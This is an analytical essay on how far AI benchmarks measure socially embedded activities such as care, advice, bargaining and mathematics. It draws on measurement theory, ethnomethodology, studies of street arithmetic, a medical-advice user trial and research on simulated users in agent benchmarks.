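An agency that buys a stocking robot for Mrs Holm can learn from a test how often the robot gets the stockings on. Whether she will be looked after also depends on who comes when it jams. Tests of advice and bargaining have similar gaps, and the criticism has the same structure in all three cases:

1. People carry out the activity partly through relationships, obligations and turn-by-turn coordination.
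2. The benchmark task leaves out some of these.
3. What the task leaves out affects whether people have done the activity at all, or how well they have done it.
4. So success on the task is weak evidence that a system has mastered the activity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. A blood test for diabetes ignores nearly everything about the patient, but it is strong evidence because people without diabetes rarely test positive. An omission weakens a test only if a system can pass without being able to handle what the test omits. The argument therefore needs another premise, that systems that can't do the activity pass nearly as often as systems that can. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

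odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | can do it) / P(pass | can't do it)

Suppose half the applicants for a nursing post would look after patients well, and 80% of those applicants, but only 20% of the others, would pass a test of writing care plans. The good applicants are four times as likely to pass (0.8/0.2 = 4), so a pass raises the odds that an applicant is good from even to four to one. Now suppose half of a group of AI systems would be good at the rest of the job, but all of them write excellent plans. The fraction is then 1, and the hospital learns nothing about the rest of the job from a pass. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect such a difference, because nurses usually learn to write care plans while looking after people, whereas a language model can learn to write them from other care plans.

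In the bargaining experiments by Pan and colleagues, for example, a high payout was no evidence of how an agent had treated the other side.

### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the argument is only that the score doesn't show that the system can do the activity. The system may well be able to do it, and a better test might show this. The strong form is that the formalized task is a different activity, so doing the task doesn't count as doing the original.

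Graham Button, Jeff Coulter, John Lee and Wes Sharrock defended a version of the strong position in *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995). They drew on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, and asked whether a machine could think or understand in the ordinary senses of those words. On this view, following a rule takes more than producing output that fits it. A person who follows a rule can appeal to it, explain what she did and accept correction from others who know it. Showing that a program's output fits the rule doesn't show that the program can do any of this.

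The strong form of the argument is convincing for promises. A program can answer every message in a test with "I'll ring you on Friday", and a grader can mark that reply as suitable, but nobody has promised anything because nobody is going to ring. The argument is much less convincing for converting a text string in Rust, since the code does the same job whoever wrote it.

Even where the strong form is right, it doesn't establish the argument's conclusion. Resuscitating a dummy is a different activity from resuscitating a patient, but a student's performance on the dummy is still good evidence of what she would do on the ward. To show that a test is poor evidence, a critic needs the premise about who can pass it, and with that premise the weak form is enough.

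The two forms also lead to different advice. Someone who accepts the weak form should try to improve the test, for instance by letting the system ask questions, but someone who accepts the strong form will expect the improved test to be yet another activity and may see little point in improving it.

### From a concept to a number

The weak form of the argument is a complaint about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Psychologists have worried about this since the 1950s because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from answers to questions.

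AI benchmarks began with narrower aims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s. Competing teams worked on the same data, and a referee scored their programs. These tasks were close to what users wanted done. Later benchmarks used the same format for much broader abilities. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came to represent visual understanding, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, came to represent general language understanding.

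Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks with a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is billed as containing everything in the world. The Muppet Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how far any benchmark falls short. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to calling them "general".

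*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from political science to set out the steps between a concept and a score. The table applies the framework's four levels to home care.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a word | "Care" in all its senses |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition | Noticing a client's needs, meeting them and answering for the result |
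| Measurement instrument | The tasks, graders and scoring rules | A set of case files and a rubric for care plans |
| Measurement | The resulting scores | 83% |

A benchmark can lose the social part of an activity in its definition or in its instrument. If a designer defines care as writing suitable plans, Mrs Holm's daughter could object to the definition. If the designer keeps "answering for the result" in the definition but writes a rubric that checks only the text, the fault is in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want designers to separate these two debates so that people who can't read the code can join the debate about the definition. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), they observed that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Researchers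 who skip the definition can leave out responsibility without ever deciding to.

Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found many such gaps. According to Branford and Kraft's summary of the review in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. Slightly under half offered neither an argument nor evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are therefore largely useless. This conclusion goes too far, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its designers never checked.

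In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, while tests of different abilities should agree less. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, tests with different labels often agreed as closely as tests with the same label. Many safety tests with the same label barely agreed. In one analysis, a shared scoring format (coefficient 0.275) predicted similar rankings better than a shared target concept did (0.138).

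One item from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, illustrates how a benchmark's label can mislead. It states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

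To limit costs and automate scoring, Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that have more than one turn or need human graders. Their study therefore can't show whether tests with more interaction would rank the models differently. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* One complaint they found was that benchmarks rely on one-off tests that ignore how models interact with people.

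### Tests are social occasions too

A tester can remove other people from a task, but somebody still has to give the test. In *Standardized Testing as an Interactional Phenomenon* (1990), Courtney Marlaire and Douglas Maynard, who also studied the plea bargains, analysed recordings of clinicians testing children. The basic sequence was the examiner's prompt, the child's answer and the examiner's acknowledgement. The examiner and the child both needed skill to produce an answer that the examiner could score, though the result is recorded as the child's alone. Marlaire and Maynard called the pair's underlying work the test's "interactional substrate".

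An invented case shows how this can affect a score. An examiner holds up a picture and asks, "What's this?" The child says, "Doggy." The examiner waits, still holding the picture. "A wolf?" says the child. "Good," says the examiner, and turns the page. Her silence gave the child a reason to try again, much as Colin's silence gave Ines a reason to expect a refusal. A stricter examiner would have marked the first answer wrong. Someone would have to compare examiners to find out how much such silences change scores.

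The people who set up an AI benchmark still decide what counts as an answer, even though the benchmark seems to have removed the examiner. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an older Stanford project that had run the same benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four. Those four required a free-form answer to match a label exactly, and HELM had given the models worked examples while Desai and colleagues had not. A human examiner would probably accept "It's a wolf" for "wolf", but an exact-match program won't, so a model without examples may lose points for its phrasing.

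Public demonstrations need even more arranging. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. In *Testing ‘AI’* (2023), a conversation between the sociologists Noortje Marres and Philippe Sormani, Sormani describes how the organizers made the match look like a contest between two players. A DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee, the control room stayed off screen, and a publicist arranged to hide the laptop under the table. Viewers therefore didn't see most of the people and machinery behind AlphaGo's play, though this doesn't make its moves any weaker.

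A test has ecological validity if people behave in it as they do in the setting it stands for. Michael Cole, Lois Hood and Ray McDermott tried to check this in *Ecological Niche Picking* (1978) by observing the same New York children in psychological tests and after-school clubs. They expected to find the mental tasks from the tests in the clubs too, but had great difficulty doing so. In a cooking club, a child who can't read the recipe may get a friend to read it while he measures the flour, so reading never becomes his task. A test keeps the task fixed and treats such help as cheating.

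Cole and colleagues concluded that experiments of this kind are ecologically invalid almost by design, because they gain control by preventing people from handling difficulties as they normally would. The Remote Labor Index's instruction not to ask questions is a similar control. But testers sometimes have good reasons for such controls. A teacher who wants to know whether a boy can read needs to stop his friend from reading to him, even if the two of them cook well together.

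### Market sums and school sums

Studies of arithmetic show how much the setting can change a score. For *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann posed as customers of five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. They later gave the same children similar problems as a formal test. One 12-year-old correctly charged 140 cruzeiros for four coconuts at 35 each. On paper, he worked out 35 × 4 as 200. He multiplied 5 by 4 and carried the 2, but he added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after, which gave him 20 tens instead of 14.

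In *Cognition in Practice* (1988), Jean Lave describes a similar gap that she and her colleagues found among California grocery shoppers. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. A researcher would typically buy, for example, 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 and give 163 rupees in change. The table shows the share of correct answers, and its Indian figures are from Kolkata.

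| Study | In the market or shop | In a school-style test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors in Recife | 98% | 37% on bare sums, 74% on word problems |
| Shoppers in California | 98% | 59% |
| Working children in Kolkata | 95–98% by the second try | 32% on division, 54% on subtraction |

The Brazilian study was tiny, and the shoppers could avoid errors by dropping a calculation that got too hard. The Indian study is much better evidence. The researchers chose the quantities themselves, and they ruled out memorized prices, help from others, stress and incentives as explanations. They also tested 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. These children did better than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

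The working children also calculated well when no real customer was waiting for change, both on imaginary sales and on spoken problems about concrete things. The format of the problem mattered a great deal, but the relationship with a customer and the duty to give correct change apparently mattered much less. These studies are strong evidence that performance in one setting may not carry over to another, but weak evidence that the missing social parts are the reason.

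They also show how a human baseline can mislead. A program that solved 40% of the division problems would beat the working children, and its developer could truthfully report a better-than-human score in arithmetic, with market traders as the baseline. But the children can do arithmetic when they sell vegetables. The baseline only measures how particular people did on a particular kind of question, and another format might have reversed the result.

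### When both sides take the same test

A defender of benchmarks may reply that the comparison is still fair because the person and the system face the same reduced task. If both must draw a logo without speaking to the client, neither has an advantage. This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is rigged, and the score shows which of them did better under those conditions.

Even under equal conditions, as with the care plans, a pass is better evidence of a person's other skills than of a model's, because people usually learn those skills along with the ones the exam tests. Professional exams for people routinely rely on such links between skills, though the links are rarely stated. Anyone who gives the same exam to a machine has to check whether they still hold.

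The equal conditions can also disadvantage one side more than the other. A designer who normally asks clients what they want loses one of her main methods, while a model trained to answer single prompts works much as usual.

### Leaving things out and predicting anyway

Every measurement leaves something out, and the omission can be harmless. A thermometer doesn't measure a patient's mood, but a doctor checking for a fever doesn't need to know it. The first two premises are therefore not an objection on their own. A critic also has to establish the third, by saying what a particular test omits and how including it could change the verdict on a particular claim. This challenge defeats the claim that models can do the work of nurses, but not the narrower claim that they write good care plans.

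A score may also predict something it doesn't contain. School grades predict how people will do in jobs that involve no exams, and a model that scores higher on today's benchmarks may also turn out to be more useful to people. Suppose a job succeeds only if the deliverable is good and the conversation with the client goes well. If these are independent, with probabilities t and s, then

P(success) = t × s

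If s stays at 0.6 while the score on a benchmark that measures only t rises from 10% to 40%, success in real jobs rises from 6% to 24%. The benchmark correctly shows a fourfold improvement, but it overstates the success rate every time. If t later reaches 100%, real success stops at 60%, and the benchmark can't show how to improve further. However, s may improve along with t, since the same models have also been getting better at conversation.

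There is good evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) estimated models' underlying abilities from many benchmark results while allowing for model size and measurement error. These estimates predicted performance on held-back benchmarks better than an existing method. The overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge tests also suggests that many benchmarks share a common factor. But the held-back tests were benchmarks too, so this result doesn't show how well the estimates would predict performance on a visit to a client.

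*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why adding a second study may not close this gap. Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well when it receives the relevant texts, and another shows that lawyers at a certain firm produce sound memos with a product built on the model. The studies can both be right and still not combine into a single argument, because the first is about the model's answers and the second is about memos that lawyers have checked. The second study may instead make the benchmark unnecessary for the firm's purposes. Reynolds also gives a real case in which an expected inference failed. Vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

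The best reply to the argument is therefore evidence that benchmark scores predict what happens when people use the system. An Oxford trial tested this for medical advice and found that the models' own scores were a poor guide to how well their users did.

### Learning social life from text

Another objection is that large language models have already learned the parts of a social activity that a task leaves out, because those parts are in their training text, so the system being tested may not lack them.

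The British sociologist Harry Collins has changed his view on this as the technology has changed. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that machines seem competent partly because people silently make up for what they lack. A calculator that converts a height of 69 inches into centimetres gives 175.26, and the user knows to say "about 175". In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and Martin Kusch distinguished actions that someone can reproduce by copying movements, such as a salute, from what they called polimorphic actions, which people must do differently as the social situation changes. Greeting is polimorphic, because someone who greets a colleague in the same way ten times in a morning is no longer greeting him. Collins thought only someone socialized into a community could manage such actions.

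Collins had also shown how much a person can learn through talk alone. After years of talking with gravitational wave physicists, he answered technical questions about their field in writing, as did one of the physicists. In 2006, nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. He had never done the physics, so his success supports the idea that language carries a great deal of a community's knowledge. But he learned the language by talking with people who knew who he was and could correct him, not by reading transcripts.

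By *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins had come to think that AI's engagement with the internet had resolved the problem of social context "to some extent" (quoted in Marres and Sormani), though he still thought the full solution was to embed AI in human communities. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), he argued that learning from the internet is not the same as socialization. In his view, language models lack the upbringing that gives people their moral grounding, so developers have to add a substitute afterwards. He allowed that future models might acquire something equivalent.

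Marres thinks the 2018 concession went too far. In her view, Collins and many computer scientists treat context as the earlier occurrences of a phrase in the data, which leaves out bodies, physical surroundings, people's presence to one another, and the new situations a machine creates when people start using it. One of her examples is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that internet users quickly taught to produce racist messages. Tay is weak evidence about current models, which are much harder to steer into producing such messages. Her point about new situations is stronger, because no archive contains people's reactions to a product that doesn't exist yet.

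The objection is strongest for the interactional part of an activity, because transcripts are full of repair, hesitation and tact, and a model can learn these patterns. A model can also learn a lot about norms from text, but knowing what people owe one another doesn't make it accountable to anyone. The relational part can't be acquired by reading either, just as a new doctor who has read everything about trust still has to earn her patients' trust.

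If models have absorbed these skills, they should show them in a test that includes other people. The objection is therefore a reason for developers to put interaction into tests, and they can't assume the result beforehand.

### The hard case: mathematics

Mathematics seems to lose little when someone turns it into a task. A problem can be stated exactly, and a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it.

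In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means that the method makes no random choices. Researchers already had a linear method that used randomness, and a deterministic one that was slower by a factor that grows almost imperceptibly. Finding a method that was both deterministic and linear had been a major open problem for decades. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers, who wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intellectual intervention. The AI was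 OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The argument about missing social parts does not refute the claim that AI can solve hard open problems in mathematics. Premise 1 is true, since mathematicians talk constantly, in seminars and at blackboards. But when the goal is a proof, talk is a means to it, and the model found one with very little talk. Researchers had also posed the problem for their own reasons, and no benchmark designer had simplified it to make it testable, so the test and the activity were the same.

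Checking a proof also depends less on other people than it once did. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, retelling and using its proof. They doubted that long formal verifications could earn the same trust, because nobody would want to read them. Mathematicians now use Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which no one needs to read in full to know that the theorem is true.

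Mathematicians nevertheless started reading the AI proofs at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, and at first almost no human understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, but the model could gather the claims she needed from different parts of it. She then gave talks to offer other researchers a "mental map" of the proof. After OpenAI disproved another conjecture later that month, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that two researchers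 had posted their own proofs, written for simplicity.

Whether this work is part of mathematics depends on what mathematics is for. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks fellow theoretical computer scientists whether their purpose is to create knowledge, spread it, teach students a way of thinking or solve society's problems. The AI proofs are enough if the purpose is only to establish which statements are true, but if people should also understand why they are true, a correct proof that nobody can follow is unfinished. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI took the second view and called the October release the beginning of a process of human understanding. They added that "only the mathematical community can undertake the assessment that is needed".

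A critic could use this to dismiss any result in the AI's favour, by defining "real" mathematics as whatever people still do after an AI has proved the theorem. Critics can avoid this by naming the activity before they see the result. Explaining a proof to people was a recognized part of mathematicians' work long before AI could prove anything, so it is legitimate to test. Models can also already help with it, as Moshkovitz's reading of the proof shows.

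Responsibility is harder to hand over. Not all of the 372 results came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI's list included partial progress on the Hodge conjecture that was retracted because of a sign error. Researchers who use AI now state who is responsible for such mistakes. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra for the ideas behind its main theorems and says that its two authors verified the correctness and originality of everything in the paper. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) reports using AI only for help with the writing, and its authors "take full responsibility" for the paper. A reader who finds a mistake in the new spanning tree algorithm will likewise write to Khanna, Putterman and Song, although the main ideas weren't theirs.

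## Putting people, or simulated people, back into the test

Advice helps only if the person who asked for it can use it, whereas a proof is correct regardless of who reads it. A test of advice therefore needs a user. Testers can recruit people, or they can use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part. Both methods face a difficulty that Garfinkel noticed in the 1960s, which is that when a conversation with a machine goes well, much of the success may be due to the person's effort.

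### Garfinkel and the first chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, between 1964 and 1966. It searched the user's message for keywords and assembled a reply from a script. If the user mentioned her mother, it asked about her family, and if it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, whom people expect to ask questions and give few answers. Some users believed that the program understood them, which Weizenbaum considered a delusion.

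Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and with a similar program called LYRIC at UCLA in 1969, but he never published the results. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues reconstructed the work from his archive in *Machine Down* (2023). In a recorded discussion, Garfinkel said that ELIZA supplied only "one half" of each exchange. The user supplied the other half by treating whatever the program typed as an answer to her last message, just as his students had found advice in a counsellor's random yeses and noes.

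When Garfinkel used LYRIC, he held back the user's side of the conversation. The program asked what was on his mind, and he typed "Uh" followed by a row of dots. It asked him to elaborate. When he typed "Well", it replied that it understood perfectly. After several more pauses, it said its opinion wasn't important and printed "MACHINE DOWN", apparently because it had crashed. A person would have taken "Uh" as the start of a turn and waited, but LYRIC treated whatever he entered as a finished message. Garfinkel's student William Korn wrote another script that responded to the word "my" with "Your what?", even when the user had typed "I'm having problems with my mother".

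The LYRIC runs are useful for showing how much an ordinary user does without noticing, but not for judging what chatbots can do now, because a current assistant would easily cope with a few hesitations. Only fifteen runs survive, and Garfinkel left little explanation of them, so the interpretation comes partly from Eisenmann and colleagues.

A note Garfinkel wrote after a run in February 1969 also applies to grading. In it he contrasted the "docile text" of a finished transcript with the conversation as it unfolds for the first time. Someone typing to LYRIC has to decide at each turn whether a strange reply is a joke, a fault or her own mistake. A grader who reads the printout afterwards knows how the conversation turned out, and may not notice that the user had to make these decisions.

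### The Oxford trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when real users have to supply their side of the conversation. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

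Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or what they already knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

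They also gave the models the full scenarios without any user. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model, in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

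The control group did better than the people using models at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models succeeded, the control group's success rate would be about 47%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while every group using a model scored below 44.2%, no better than the control group.

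Information was first lost when participants described the case to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which details matter. The models working alone were given descriptions written by doctors who did know, which gave them the same kind of advantage that the briefs in the Remote Labor Index gave its agents.

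The models also caused some of the problems. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model rightly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss occurred when information passed from the model back to the participant. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Naming fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a correct one. One participant trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test it.

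Experts can lose information in the same way. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The trial has important limits. The participants weren't ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it better or be too frightened to describe it well. No group talked to a doctor through the same chat window, so we don't know how much information would have gone missing between two people. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may produce better questions and clearer recommendations, though Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher medical scores would lead to better results for users.

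A test's format can also mislead when no users take part. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this about tests of how well consumer health AI judges urgency, using rewritten patient cases that clinicians had reviewed. A model that does badly in one format might do better in another, so failures need the same scrutiny as successes. But the study had no human participants, so it can't show how people would do with the same models.

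### Why the cheaper tests missed it

Before running a trial with over a thousand people, a developer would want to know whether a cheaper test could predict the result. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests.

The researchers first took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right. Overall, the exam scores were almost unrelated to how well participants did.

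The second test replaced each participant with a model that received the scenario and consulted the same assistants. These simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right about the course of action or all ten were wrong.

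A useful simulation could be too optimistic if it at least showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line for each model:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If b were 1, a scenario that was 30 points easier for simulated patients would also be 30 points easier for people. For the course of action, b was between 0.20 and 0.33, so the same scenario would be only 6 to 10 points easier for people. For naming conditions, b was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict which scenarios people would find easier. The estimates are rough because each line is based on ten scenarios, and real people's averages would probably vary less than the simulation's all-or-nothing results anyway. Still, a developer relying on this simulation would have had little idea which scenarios people would get wrong.

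### How a simulated user works

Simulated users are most common in tests of agents that carry out tasks for customers. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The model might be told to ask to exchange a black lamp it bought for a brass one, and to accept a refund if the brass one is sold out. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and it has to find out who the customer is, what they want and whether the policy allows it. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the correct final state and whether the agent gave any information the task required. It awards 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

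A simulated customer can return the same lamp as often as the tester likes, wording the request a little differently each time. This lets τ-bench measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, were all successful is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The benchmark averages this over all its tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 0.75, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. A shop would want to know this, because four customers with the same problem expect the same treatment. Testers would struggle to measure it with people, who would learn from each attempt.

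*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which both the agent and the simulated user can act on a shared environment. In a technical support call, for instance, the agent may need the customer to change a setting on his phone and report what happened. Like the photocopier, the agent may not be able to see what the user did.

The instructions that turn a model into a user are fairly simple. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a review of two research projects, describes their common elements as a role, some hidden information and rules for the conversation. The instructions for one simulated traveller specified a trip for two people, visiting two cities in New York, with Mexican and Indian food and a budget of $6,300. Another project instructed the simulated user to be vague at first so that the assistant would have to ask for details. This gives the assistant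 a chance at repair, but the vagueness is planned, whereas a real traveller may be vague because she hasn't thought about the budget yet.

Recordings of real conversations can't fully replace simulated users. If the assistant answered at once, the recording doesn't show how the user would have replied to a clarifying question. A simulated user can at least produce a reply whether the assistant answers or asks a question.

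### Real customers and simulated ones

*UserProxyBench* scores simulated users on whether they follow their instructions, which its designers distinguish from whether they behave like people. A simulated customer could follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer. Checking whether simulated users behave like people requires putting people in their place, as two studies did in 2026.

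*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and these differences could change how often the agent succeeded. Many of the simulated users also rated the conversations higher than people did. The researchers also found that τ-bench's score of 1 or 0 leaves out much of the quality of the exchange. For example, an agent that completes the task gets a 1 whether it asks for the customer's address once or three times.

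In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-bench's shop tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of difficult tasks and 60% of moderate ones with real users, but on 20% and 70% with simulated users. With equal numbers of each task, both averages are 45%, and a tester who compared only the averages would think the simulation was accurate.

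The simulated users also matched speakers of African American English and Indian English less well than they matched other speakers. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers might therefore miss problems that affect particular groups.

These differences matter even more if developers train agents with simulated users, as some have begun to do. An agent that has practised on simulated customers who volunteer every detail and rarely complain could become good at serving them rather than real customers. The workers who tried CollabLLM, which was trained on simulated future turns, wrote in shorter fragments than the simulated users, showed more emotion and changed direction without warning. They still preferred it to the model it was based on, so training with an imperfect simulation can help real people.

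### Making simulated talk less polite

If simulated people are too cooperative, testers could try telling them to be difficult. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this works. Its framework, CoCoEval, uses transcripts of real meetings and debates. A model receives a summary of the discussion and the previous 30 turns, then writes the next 30 for all the speakers. Another model compares this version with what people said by counting ten kinds of behaviour, such as misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers. It also rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness.

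The table gives the average ratings for people and for GPT-4.1 when it wrote one turn at a time.

| Who produced the 30 turns | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, told to write human-like conversation | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1, also given a list of the ten behaviours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on human conversations | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Without the list, the model's speakers were far too agreeable. With it, they became far too difficult, even though the model was instructed to match how often people did these things. The version trained on human conversations had almost the same average ratings as people, but for the wrong reason. Its speakers repeated themselves far too much, and in one meeting they took turns saying things like "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". Only the count of separate behaviours revealed this problem.

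Conversation analysts would object to some of the categories. In the example of "repetition," a colleague promises to bring some documents and the listener checks the agreement by asking, "So you will bring the documents, right?" In the example of "unclear intent," a speaker asked to agree or disagree answers "Maybe," which may be a polite way of disagreeing. Kamoi and colleagues also had a model remove fillers and other disfluencies from the business and academic meetings, so something like Colin's "Ooh. Well" might have been removed. Because one model wrote every speaker's turns, the results don't directly measure how it would play a single customer.

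### When a simulated user is good enough

One test with simulated users has done better when checked against people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, which counts how often a chatbot shows 14 behaviours that present it as human or friendly, such as claiming to have feelings. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed many of them.

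The researchers then had 1,101 people talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. About half used a version instructed to show many of these behaviours, and the rest used a version instructed to show few. AnthroBench scored the first version much higher, and people also rated it as seeming more human, giving it an average of 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the other version.

This was an easier check than the one in Oxford. It compared two versions of a single model that the researchers had deliberately made very different, so it doesn't show that AnthroBench could rank four similar chatbots correctly. It also didn't test whether the simulated user behaves as people do. Crowdworkers rated the simulated user's messages as more human than the assistants' in the same conversations (4.46 against 3.47), but they were judging finished transcripts, and a message can seem human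 to a reader even if few real users would have typed it.

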